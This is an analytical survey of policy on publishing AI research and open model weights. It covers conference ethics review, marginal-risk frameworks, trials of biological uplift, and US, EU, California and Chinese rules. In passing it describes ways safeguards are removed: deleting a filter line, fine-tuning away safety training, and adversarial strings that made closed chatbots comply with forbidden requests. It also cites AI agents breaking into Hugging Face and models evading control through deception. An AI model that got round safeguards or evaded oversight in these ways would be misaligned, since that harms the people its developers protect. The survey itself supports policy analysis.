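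One paper with a public review described how to identify chess players from their style of play. The organisers worried that similar methods could identify people from other behaviour, and would accept the paper only if the authors addressed this. The authors added a section arguing that it was better to study this kind of identification first in a harmless setting like chess. Shevlane points out that the introduction had presented chess as a test for more general methods. The new section changed the justification for the work, and the conference published the paper.

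Shevlane read the reviews of 14 papers and concluded that the process governed how researchers wrote about risk more than the risk itself. Liu and colleagues studied a larger set, and their results partly qualify this conclusion. About 70% of the reviews discussed matters such as bias, surveillance and ethically doubtful datasets, while 22% dealt with breaches of policy, such as missing approval documents. Ethics reviewers clearly thought about social harm, but they could do little about it except ask for a better discussion.

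Ethics reviewers could do more about problems in the research itself than about harms from its later use. A reviewer can ask whether participants consented, or whether the authors used a dataset that its creators have withdrawn, and the authors can usually correct the problem. One 2021 paper used brain scans from monkeys to improve a computer vision system. The ethics reviewers asked how the researchers had treated the monkeys and whether an oversight board had approved the work, and the authors added the details. When another paper used a headband to measure mental workload, the ethics reviewers concentrated on protecting the participants' data, not on what might happen if employers or governments used such headbands.

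Harms that build up over many papers are much harder to review this way. Suppose 100 papers each reduce the remaining errors of face recognition by 2%. Each author can truthfully say that their paper makes little difference, but together the papers eliminate about 87% of the errors, which might be enough to make mass surveillance practical. Shevlane and Dafoe had recommended judging a whole line of research for this reason, but conference reviewers receive one paper at a time. One ethics reviewer noted that people could misuse a technique for generating images, but did not think this should prevent the paper's acceptance, since the concern was not unique to that technique. That was fair to the authors, but if reviewers reason this way about every paper in the area, none of the reviewers will take the combined effect into account.

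Asking authors to consider only their own paper can even remove a danger from the discussion. In a paper submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the authors wrote that their work was relevant to building AI with general, human-like abilities, which might escape human control. When a reviewer asked them to address the implications of this specific paper more carefully, they deleted the concern and wrote that they could not currently foresee any negative social effects. But loss of control is not a rare worry among researchers. In a 2022 survey of people who work on language processing, 36% thought it plausible that AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as all-out nuclear war.

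A conference's only real penalty is rejection, which is too severe to use against a whole field. Rejecting every paper that might contribute to a dangerous ability would remove much of the programme, including many of the best papers. OpenAI had delayed publishing its GPT-3 paper because it feared speeding up progress towards more capable systems, but NeurIPS gave the paper a Best Paper award. Rejecting it would have achieved little beyond withholding recognition, because the paper had been online since May 2020.

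The Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) made six recommendations for responsible publication, some of which would address these weaknesses. It advised research leaders to review a project's possible consequences earlier, when they have more options than a conference has once the work is finished. It distinguished these consequences from research ethics, which concerns how researchers conduct a study and treat the people and data involved. It also listed paradigm-shifting work as potentially higher risk, which would have directed more scrutiny to papers like GPT-3's. However, early review depends on laboratories being willing to question their own projects, and the Partnership could not compel them to.

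### Later requirements

NeurIPS kept its ethics review. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) describes the review as a way to improve ethical awareness among authors and reviewers. In 2023 the conference adopted a formal Code of Ethics. NeurIPS (2023) reported that reviewers flagged 502 papers that year (3.77% of submissions), compared with 474 (4.37%) the year before.

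Other conferences had already adopted similar policies. The main language-processing conferences asked for some form of impact statement and carried out ethics reviews. The ethics chairs of one of them, NAACL, wrote in 2021 that they hoped reviewers would eventually consider a paper's effects on society as routinely as its clarity. The computer vision conference CVPR strongly encouraged authors to discuss ethical and social implications, and ICLR encouraged but did not require an ethics statement.

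By 2025 NeurIPS was rejecting papers without review if they lacked the completed checklist. The checklist covers effects on society and, for models or datasets with a high risk of misuse, safeguards on their release. Authors can answer no to a question if they explain why. ICML required a separate impact statement, as NeurIPS had in 2020. But if a paper's consequences were the familiar ones of advancing machine learning, its authors could meet the requirement with a standard sentence that ICML supplied, without naming any harms.

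## How much risk does releasing model weights add?

By 2023, the sharpest disagreement about sharing AI research was over trained models rather than papers. That July, Meta published the weights of Llama 2, a family of language models, while OpenAI and Anthropic sold access to GPT-4 and Claude 2 but kept the weights private. People on both sides accepted that a developer cannot recall weights once others have downloaded them. They disagreed about the marginal risk of a release, which is the danger it adds when would-be attackers already have search engines, image editors and commercial chatbots.

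### The case for keeping some models closed

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, argued that some models likely to appear soon would be too risky to open-source, at least at first. They meant general-purpose systems that often match or outperform people across a broad range of mental tasks. They accepted that open-source development had done more good than harm so far, and that the models of 2023 were arguably not yet capable enough to pose the most extreme risks.

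They expected later models to help people build biological or chemical weapons or attack critical infrastructure. They thought publishing such models would help attackers more than defenders, and that developers could get many of the benefits of openness in less risky ways.

Much of the evidence concerns how easily someone with the weights can undo a developer's precautions. Users could remove the safety filter from the image generator Stable Diffusion by deleting one line of code. They could also restore suppressed abilities by training the model further. A company that offers such training through an API can inspect the examples a customer supplies, but nobody inspects them when the training runs on the customer's own computer. Adding a dangerous ability is harder than deleting a filter, because it takes suitable data and some skill.

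Llama 2, like BLOOM, cost far less to use than to train. Seger and colleagues estimated that training the largest version cost $1.7 million to $3.4 million, while renting the hardware to run it cost about $4 an hour. An attacker who needs only one serious flaw in a power company's software might not have to run the model for long.

Releasing one model's weights can also weaken the safeguards on other models. In 2023 researchers used two open models to generate strings of characters that, when added to a forbidden request, made a chatbot comply. The strings also worked on GPT-4, Google's Bard and Claude, whose weights were private. But the research also supports the case for release, because it let the researchers alert three companies to a shared weakness.

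Fixes to a released model are less likely to spread than fixes to ordinary software. A software update usually benefits the person who installs it, but a safety update to a model often removes an ability, and someone who wants that ability will keep the old copy.

Seger and colleagues then considered other ways to get the benefits of openness. Developers could give outside researchers deeper access through a special API, let approved people download the weights, or pay the public to report safety problems. But a researcher who needs the developer's permission may be unable to ask the most awkward questions, so Seger and colleagues suggested that an independent body decide who gets access.

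Like Shevlane, they doubted that opening models gives the general public much say over AI. They recommended regulation and methods such as citizens' assemblies to give the public more say.

They mainly advised developers to assess a model's risks before releasing its weights, including what it could do after someone modified it. They also wanted governments to enforce safety measures where the stakes were high enough. They explained how publication could increase harm but did not measure the increase.

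### Six steps for measuring the added risk

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out a way to measure the risk that releasing model weights adds. They agreed that open models are hard to monitor and impossible to recall, but objected that many warnings described what an open model could do and not what people could already do without one. For instance, an open language model can provide accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but so can public websites.

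Their method has six steps, which can be illustrated with fraudulent emails. The analyst first identifies a specific threat, such as a small criminal group that writes personalised emails to trick employees into revealing passwords. The second step is to find out how much of this fraud exists without open models, and the third is to identify existing defences, such as spam filters. The fourth is to look for evidence that open models make the problem worse. If filters catch fraudulent emails equally well whether a person or a machine wrote them, the added risk may be small. The fifth step is to ask how easily defenders could adapt to any new risk, and the sixth is to state the assumptions and uncertainties behind the answer.

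Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies, including Seger and colleagues' discussion of cyberattacks. The others covered biological weapons, disinformation, targeted email fraud, voice-cloning scams, sexual images of people who had not consented, and child sexual abuse material. Six of the seven analyses were incomplete. Kapoor and colleagues said these six were not enough on their own to show that open models had increased the risk, but stressed that this did not make them wrong.

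They also worked through two cases themselves.

| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Altered sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| Existing risk | Attackers already use automated tools | People already use image editors and face-swapping programs |
| Existing defences | Defenders use similar tools and pay people who report flaws | Websites can remove the images |
| Evidence of added risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with open models | Many real cases, some with models adapted to depict one person |
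| New defences | Models can help find flaws and explain malicious software | Difficult, because the models run on a phone or laptop |
| Important assumption | Defenders keep better access to the best tools | People will go on misusing models already released |
| Added risk in early 2024 | Low | Considerable |

The framework therefore does not automatically favour openness. When a group of researchers who were broadly optimistic about open models applied it to sexual images, they concluded that those models were already doing serious harm.

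The low rating for software flaws has held up less well. It depended on the assumption that the balance between attackers and defenders would not change dramatically as models improved. By June 2026, Anthropic's partners were using Claude Mythos Preview to find serious software flaws faster than people could check and patch them. Mythos was a closed model, so this does not prove that open models had become dangerous. But anyone applying the 2024 rating to an open model of similar ability would need to repeat the analysis first.

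Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that their method is not enough on its own to decide whether to release a model. It does not compare the added risk with the benefits, and it cannot cover unforeseen dangers. They also left out AI takeover scenarios, which they considered speculative.

The two papers differ most on who has to produce the evidence. Kapoor and colleagues wanted researchers to show a significant added risk before governments considered further restrictions. Seger and colleagues wanted developers to assess the risk before release, because publishing a model, unlike withholding it, can't be undone. This is a good reason to wait if someone will use the time to run the missing studies. Otherwise, waiting deprives researchers and small companies of the model without producing any new evidence.

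### Added to what?

An estimate of added risk depends on the baseline, which is the situation the analyst compares the release with. Kapoor and colleagues allowed for several baselines, including existing technology and the same model behind an API. They warned against assuming that the API version would be safe, because its safeguards can also fail.

A new open image generator that can produce sexual images of real people adds a lot of risk compared with image-editing software, because it takes much less skill to use. It also adds risk compared with a commercial generator that blocks most such requests. But it may add almost no risk compared with the open generators that people have already downloaded. That last comparison is the most favourable to the developer, and it becomes more so each time somebody publishes another model.

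A series of releases can therefore add up to a large increase in risk even though each one passes review. Suppose the risk starts at 100, and each of ten releases raises it by 3%. A reviewer who allows increases of up to 5% over the previous release will approve all ten, and the risk will end at about 134 (100 × 1.03¹⁰). A reviewer who allows a total increase of up to 10% over the starting point will reject the fourth.

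The fixed baseline has its own problem, because by the time the reviewer considers the fourth release, the first three are already public and the risk is about 109. Rejecting the fourth prevents a rise to about 113, which is only three or four points. Critics can fairly say that the series has changed a great deal, even though the developer is right that its own model changes little. The problem of counterfactual possession therefore recurs with every release.

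Better defences could offset the increases. If defences improved enough to cut the risk by 3% after each release, the risk would finish at about 99. Whether small increases matter therefore depends on how quickly defences improve, which also needs to be measured.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts produced with the involvement of 30 countries, warns that small increases in risk across successive releases can add up to a substantial one, even when each release looks acceptable. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, cite this warning and the report's view that the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk. The report also cautions that such comparisons need a shared baseline, which people often struggle to establish, and Zhang (2026) repeats this caution in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy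 for Pre-Release Risk Management*.

### A laboratory trial with novices

Biological weapons feature in most arguments for withholding weights, and language models do very well on written tests of biology. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute states that models outperform experts with doctorates on open-ended questions and on troubleshooting laboratory work. These results do not show that a beginner with a chatbot could do the laboratory work by hand.

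*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial that tested this directly. Researchers assigned 153 novices either to use language models or to rely on the internet alone while they attempted a series of laboratory tasks. The researchers registered their analysis plan before they learned which group was which, and independent judges assessed the participants' work. Earlier hands-on studies were rare, and many had ten participants or fewer.

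Only 5.2% of the group with language models completed the whole series of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without them. That is about four people against five, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The group with language models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with a slight disadvantage, no effect or a large advantage.

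The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers. It cannot rule out a moderate benefit, because so few people in either group finished. It also provides little evidence about models released since, or about people who already have some training and might gain more from advice. The trial compared language models with the internet, not open models with closed ones, so even if a similar trial later found a large effect, researchers would still need to work out how much of the danger came from publishing the weights.

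### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. Before the release, OpenAI's researchers trained the model further for biological and cyber misuse, as an attacker might, and compared it with open and closed models. This is more informative than testing the model as released, because an attacker would remove its safety training.

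Zhang reports that the larger version of gpt-oss scored 1.2 percentage points below o3, then OpenAI's leading closed model, on a test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting. Other leading open models, including DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, performed about as well. The best models came within five points of a human expert's estimated score. OpenAI concluded that the release could add slightly to the biological abilities of open models, and published the weights.

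The release of gpt-oss added little to what other open models could already do, and it appears to add no ability beyond o3's. But two models with the same score can still carry different risks. OpenAI could monitor o3's users and close their accounts, which it cannot do to someone running gpt-oss at home.

The tests also show only what OpenAI's researchers got the model to do. Another group might find better training data or a better method, and could keep trying for years after the release. Finally, a high score on questions about laboratory work does not guarantee success in a laboratory, as the trial with novices suggests.

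### How far open models trail closed ones

The further open models lag behind closed ones, the longer the most dangerous abilities stay under their developers' control. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

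The Decoder reported that the open models were also much cheaper to run, and that AISI warned that defenders have less time to prepare for new kinds of attack. If the gap also holds for the most restricted models, the defenders in Project Glasswing have roughly half a year to patch their systems before anyone can download an equivalent model.

However, a gap in months does not measure harm. When models are improving quickly, five months may separate a model that finds simple flaws from one that can break into a well-protected browser. An average over many tasks can also hide a large difference on the hardest ones. AISI and its American counterpart later tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which had impressed people by nearly matching the best US models in general performance. The Decoder reported that on offensive cyber tasks, K3 outperformed GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading US models by a wide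 margin and failed at the most difficult attacks. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping with the attacks it was capable of.

Both opponents and supporters of open release can use the short gap between closed and open models to argue their case. Opponents can say that any dangerous capability in a closed model will soon be available to everyone. Supporters can reply that a company that keeps its weights private delays this by only a few months and gives up the benefits of openness in the meantime. Both conclusions need evidence about what attackers and defenders do during those months.

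### The July 2026 letter and Amodei's reply

Kimi K3 also set off a political argument. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the model alarmed Silicon Valley because it cost so much less than its US rivals. The Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of copying US models through distillation, or training one model on another's outputs.

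On 24 July a group of technology companies, led by Nvidia and Microsoft according to Fortune (2026), published an open letter defending open weights. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by 2 August. They included Google, Meta and, after some delay, OpenAI.

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argued that open models let universities and smaller firms build on advanced AI without training their own, keep prices down, and free customers from dependence on one supplier. Its signatories acknowledged "real and distinct risks", since nobody can control weights after release and modified versions are hard to trace. But they thought attackers would use advanced AI anyway, so defenders needed models of comparable ability.

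The signatories also argued that closed models have their own dangers. If hospitals, banks and government agencies all depend on a few closed models, one failure can affect all of them, and outsiders may be unable to foresee it. With open models, more people can look for weaknesses and develop safeguards. The signatories asked policymakers to avoid premature restrictions and to base protections on demonstrated harms.

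Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July in a post on behalf of the company, whose absence from the list of signatories had attracted attention. He said Anthropic had never advocated a ban, and he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wrote that forbidding US businesses to use Chinese models would protect companies like his from competition but do little for safety, because legitimate US businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning attacks.

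His greatest fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. Whether the weights are public hardly affects this danger, and a model that a government keeps secret could be the worst case. He also feared cyberattacks, biological attacks and seriously misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. He thought open weights could increase these risks, because guardrails are hard to apply and nobody can withdraw a released model.

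He proposed restricting China's access to advanced chips, acting against large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from universities and start-ups, would be exempt.

Amodei agreed with the signatories about access and customer control, and to some extent about competition. He rejected their confidence that openness makes safeguards easier to develop and helps defenders more than attackers. His main example was biology, where he worried that a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case.

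Both sides wanted evidence to settle the matter, but at different times. Actual harm is the clearest evidence, and it may come soon enough for the developer of a closed model to respond, but by then the release of an open model can't be reversed. This favours Amodei's proposal to test before release, at least for models that might cause very large harms. But tests may be inconclusive. Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger as saying that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. In February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help state programmes with moderate resources develop weapons of mass destruction. Amodei did not say whether a developer should publish the weights when tests leave that kind of doubt.

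Companies on both sides have a commercial interest in their position, though this does not discredit either position. Anthropic sells access to closed models, while Nvidia sells chips that run open models and many of the other signatories build products on open models.

### Thresholds for models that nobody can recall

In their framework, Tse and colleagues try to turn these arguments into a procedure. They are from Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, the company that develops the GLM models. The framework applies only to open models whose abilities in risky areas approach or match the best available.

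A company with a closed model can tolerate a fairly dangerous ability if it monitors users and blocks harmful requests. Tse and colleagues conclude that an open model should count as too dangerous at a lower level of ability, because these protections disappear when the developer publishes the weights. They ask developers to test the most dangerous version that a well-resourced group could produce, for example by training the model on harmful examples or editing its weights.

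People who obtain released weights range from ordinary users and skilled developers to professional teams and groups with resources comparable to the original developer's. The largest models are expensive to run and modify, but the danger isn't limited to a few well-funded groups, because one professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the result for everyone else to download.

How much danger is acceptable also depends on society's ability to prevent harm and recover from it. Companies that sell synthetic DNA might screen their orders, for example, or network operators might improve their security. A model that is too dangerous to release one year could therefore be acceptable the next. This idea is harder to apply across countries, because a developer cannot publish weights only to the societies that are ready for them.

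Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones.

| Zone | Judgement | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Risk is broadly acceptable, even after harmful modification | Publish the weights, with documentation and monitoring of effects |
| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with added precautions | Release in stages, restrict access to approved users, or offer an API while deciding about the weights |
| Red | Risk is unacceptable | Suspend or postpone release |

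The framework's example of a cautious release is GLM-5.3, from August 2026. Z.AI first let selected security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then widened access and offered an API. It published the weights after completing its safety evaluations. OpenAI had released weaker versions of GPT-2 first, whereas Z.AI staged access to a single model, so testers could examine the system the public would eventually receive. The example comes from one of the organisations that wrote the framework, and it doesn't show what Z.AI would have done if the tests had gone badly.

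Under the framework, how much testing a model needs depends on its marginal risk. A model that exceeds the best closed models needs the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, while one well below them needs only lighter checks. This saves effort but brings back the problem of the moving baseline, because as closed models improve, an open model with the same dangerous ability will qualify for lighter checks. Tse and colleagues partly address this by telling developers to review periodically whether the combined effect of many releases has changed the appropriate threshold. But they set no numerical limits and leave the decision to an overall judgement, so two developers could follow the procedure and put the same model in different zones.

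Tse and colleagues also leave loss of control out of the risks they analyse, because they found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. Amodei, by contrast, listed alignment problems among his reasons for concern about open models. The lack of evidence is only weakly reassuring, since Tse and colleagues point out that developers cannot observe how people use published weights. They promise to add the risk if evidence emerges, but by then the weights may already be in wide use. If a published model turns out to belong in the red zone, its developer can only ask hosting sites and downstream companies to help contain the damage.

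## Which risks have laws and export rules written into release policy?

Tse and colleagues' framework leaves each developer to decide whether its own model is too dangerous to publish. A law needs a clearer criterion, because companies have to know in advance whether it applies to them. Since 2023 officials and legislators have mostly used a compute threshold, which is the number of training operations (single additions or multiplications) above which a rule applies. A developer can estimate this number before training begins, but nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists. Because computation is only a proxy for danger, where a government sets the threshold depends on which harms it has in mind.

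### The US order of 2023

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an order on AI that introduced the term "dual-use foundation model". *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) defines this as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition gives two examples of misuse (helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and enabling powerful cyberattacks) and one of loss of control (evading human control through deception). Other sections of the order dealt with discrimination and jobs, but neither could make a model "dual-use".

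The clause about modification matters most for open weights. In notes on the order published by CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, staff member Paul Scharre explains that the clause is there because undoing a model's safety training may cost only a few hundred dollars.

The definition is hard to apply to a model that nobody has tested, so the order also set numerical thresholds for reporting, to last until the Commerce Department wrote better ones. Developers had to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. Developers' reports had to cover their training plans, how they protected the weights, and how the model did in safety tests. They could still publish the weights afterwards, which would make the information about protecting them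 of little use.

Biden left the question of open weights to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, which reported in July 2024. The NTIA considered weapons, cyberattacks, sexual images of real people, competition and the United States' position in the world. It also asked about marginal risk. It concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights, but it did not rule out restricting them later. It recommended that the government gather evidence, decide what would count as a warning sign, and act if one appeared. This put the burden of proof on people who wanted restrictions, as Kapoor and colleagues had proposed a few months earlier.

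Members of Congress were mainly discussing misuse at the time. In a letter, Senator Reed's office (2024) quoted a warning that a would-be terrorist might trick a publicly available model into explaining how to build weapons of mass destruction, and approved of the order's focus on such weapons and on cyberattacks.

### Europe's exemption for open models

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, applies to every general-purpose model offered in the EU. Developers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training data. Article 53 exempts developers from the first two duties if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, its architecture and information on how to use it. They must still meet the other two, which protect copyright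 holders.

Developers lose this exemption if the model poses a "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model is capable enough to pose this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk.

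The Act defines systemic risk far more broadly than the US order defined dual use. It covers large effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and its introductory text lists disinformation and discrimination as well as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. A model's reach, meaning how many people and businesses use it, also counts, so a mediocre model used in many products could qualify even if it could not help a terrorist. Publishing a model's weights for free gives the developer an exemption, but it also helps the model spread, which may help bring it under the stricter rules.

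### California's two attempts

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause at least $500 million in damage, and comparable harm from an AI system acting with little human oversight. The bill covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million.

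SB 1047 allowed developers to publish model weights, but it barred them from releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Its requirement that developers be able to shut a model down applied only to copies they controlled. However, a developer remained partly responsible for versions that other people made by training the model further, unless those people had spent at least $10 million. A developer that published weights would therefore have had to consider what strangers might do with them, which was the main reason supporters of open models opposed the bill.

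Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. This is a fair criticism of any single compute threshold. The 2023 order had partly avoided the problem by setting a lower compute limit for biology models.

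A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and focused on disclosure. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's or user's control. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing such risks. Publishing weights counts as deployment, so a developer must issue a report on the model by then, but the law does not let officials stop the release.

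SB 53 also has its own version of marginal risk. It doesn't count the risk from information a model provides if that information is available in much the same form from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer therefore can't cite earlier models that give the same dangerous advice to argue that its own model is harmless, even if those models remain available. This keeps the baseline from moving with each new release.

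### A control on secret weights only

In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, an export rule that covered advanced chips and model weights. The rule added a control on "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". A company needed a licence to send the weights of such a model abroad if training had taken at least 10²⁶ operations.

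The rule did not apply to published weights. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a forum post critical of the policy, quotes BIS's explanation that the economic and social benefits of publishing weights without a licence "currently outweigh the risks posed by those models". The rule also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one, so the release of each stronger open model would have exempted more closed models. The post calls the control largely symbolic for these reasons.

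The American export control on model weights exempted published models. That made sense if the aim was to stop foreign governments and companies from obtaining America's best secret models, since everyone already had the published ones. It made less sense if the aim was to keep dangerous abilities away from attackers, because a company that could not send its weights to one foreign customer could still publish them for everyone. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a CSIS paper, pointed out that the control also gave countries that resented it a reason to publish their models, since it covered weights that foreign developers had trained on American-controlled hardware.

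The Trump administration withdrew the rule before companies had to comply. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports that BIS promised a replacement and told its enforcement officials to ignore the requirements due to take effect on 15 May.

### Two open-weight models under the same rules

Suppose one laboratory publishes a text model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and another publishes a model trained on DNA and protein sequences with 5 × 10²³. The text model took 60 times as much computation. The table applies each threshold as written, including those in rules no longer in force.

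| Rule | Threshold | Text model | Biology model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU presumption of systemic risk | 10²⁵ | Covered, at 3 times the threshold | Not covered, at a twentieth of it |
| 2023 order, general models | 10²⁶ | Not covered, at 30% of it | Not covered, at 0.5% of it |
| 2023 order, biological models | 10²³ | Does not apply | Covered, at 5 times the threshold |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Not covered | Not covered |
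| 2025 export rule | 10²⁶, closed weights only | Not covered | Not covered |

In Europe, the text model's developer loses the open-source exemption and has to assess risks ranging from cyberattacks to discrimination. The biology model probably isn't a general-purpose model under the Act, because the Commission's guidelines reserve that term mainly for models that can produce language, or make pictures or video from text. The 2023 order covers the biology model but not the text model, because a fairly small model could be dangerous if trained on certain data. The export rule covers neither model, because both are too small. Even if they were a thousand times larger, publication would exempt them.

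The thresholds determine only which developer has to investigate and report what it finds, not which model is more dangerous. The biology model might only predict the shapes of harmless proteins, and the text model might be good at writing malicious software.

### From misuse to national competition

Trump revoked the 2023 order, including its reporting rule, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed a new order, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", which called for the plan that the White House published that July.

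America's AI Action Plan sets no compute threshold and puts no legal duty on developers. It lets developers choose between open and closed release but says the government should create a supportive environment for open models. Rogin and Frankel, in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI*, quote its reasoning that open models could become global standards in some areas of business and research and therefore "have geostrategic value". The 2023 order's section on open weights had mentioned benefits to innovation and the danger that people would remove a model's safeguards. By 2025 the government had begun to worry that the world would build on another country's models.

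The Action Plan still recommended testing whether the most powerful models could help with cyberattacks and weapons development, and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Laws on systemic and catastrophic risk in Europe and California stayed in place. The change was mainly in US federal policy on publishing weights, where encouragement to publish replaced a duty to report and a formal study of the risks.

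Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 made misuse a central concern again. Around the start of June, Trump signed an order that created a category of "covered frontier models". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as expanding voluntary national security oversight without requiring licences or approval before release. It also notes that some of the order's tasks resemble those in the earlier order Trump had revoked.

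*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department soon went further. Its directive of 12 June required a licence before any foreign person could have access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality at login, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to Lawfare, the directive was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model rather than to chips, since the 2025 rule never took effect. The government later reversed the decision.

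Openly published models gained from the episode, because the directive applied only to closed models and so gave foreign customers a good reason to choose open ones. The day after the directive, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a permissive licence and advertised that any business could run it on its own hardware. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model based on Alibaba's Qwen. Lawfare interprets both releases as responses to the directive.

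### American proposals to restrict or promote open weights

GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026) reported that, after the release of Kimi K3, the White House considered sanctions that included putting Chinese AI laboratories on the Entity List. Americans need a licence to do certain kinds of business with the foreign organisations on this Commerce Department list. Moonshot denied the accusation that it had distilled American models, and several researchers doubted that the accusation was technically plausible.

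This argument concerns different harms from those in the 2023 order. Rogin and Frankel describe a fear that China could gain influence over technical standards, safety rules and even the political assumptions in software that hospitals and banks use. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* lists evidence that the models themselves may be untrustworthy. In a US government test in 2025, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used common tricks to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. The security company CrowdStrike found that mentioning subjects such as Tibet made another DeepSeek model up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws. However, there is no public evidence that the Chinese government has planted a hidden weakness in any of these models.

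A compute threshold does not help with such problems, because they depend on who trained the model and how. They also concern harm to the people who adopt a model, whereas the earlier rules were about harm its users might do to others.

The Manhattan Institute wants American companies to compete by publishing more. It proposes protecting laboratories from antitrust law, so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation, if they commit to releasing capable open-weight models on a regular schedule. Each model would first need to pass an independent risk evaluation. The July 2026 industry letter, which had "American AI leadership" in its title, had also treated openness as a national advantage. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that if American rules penalise open models, other countries will take the lead in them.

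This side gained a good example that July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's staff asked leading American models for help analysing the attack, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests. The staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, which they could run on their own servers. The case shows that restrictions can hinder defenders, but it doesn't show how often open models help attackers.

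U.S. Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would turn much of SB 53's approach into federal law and override state rules. Before reading the whole bill, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #179 Part 2* that he thought the full licensing scheme applied only to companies with very large revenue and spending on AI. One early critic accepted that the bill would not end open-source AI but feared that a regulator could lower the thresholds later. Mowshowitz replied that no law can deal with catastrophic risks if it also guarantees that anyone may always publish any model. He is right about the logic, but the critic's fear is also reasonable, because people who invest in open models need some idea of what a future regulator could do.

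### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's catalogue of controlled exports. China had also added algorithms to the catalogue in 2020, after Trump threatened to ban TikTok (The Straits Times, *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, 2026). *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (CNAS, 2026) describes the new draft as a potential shift in Beijing's longtime support for open-weight models.

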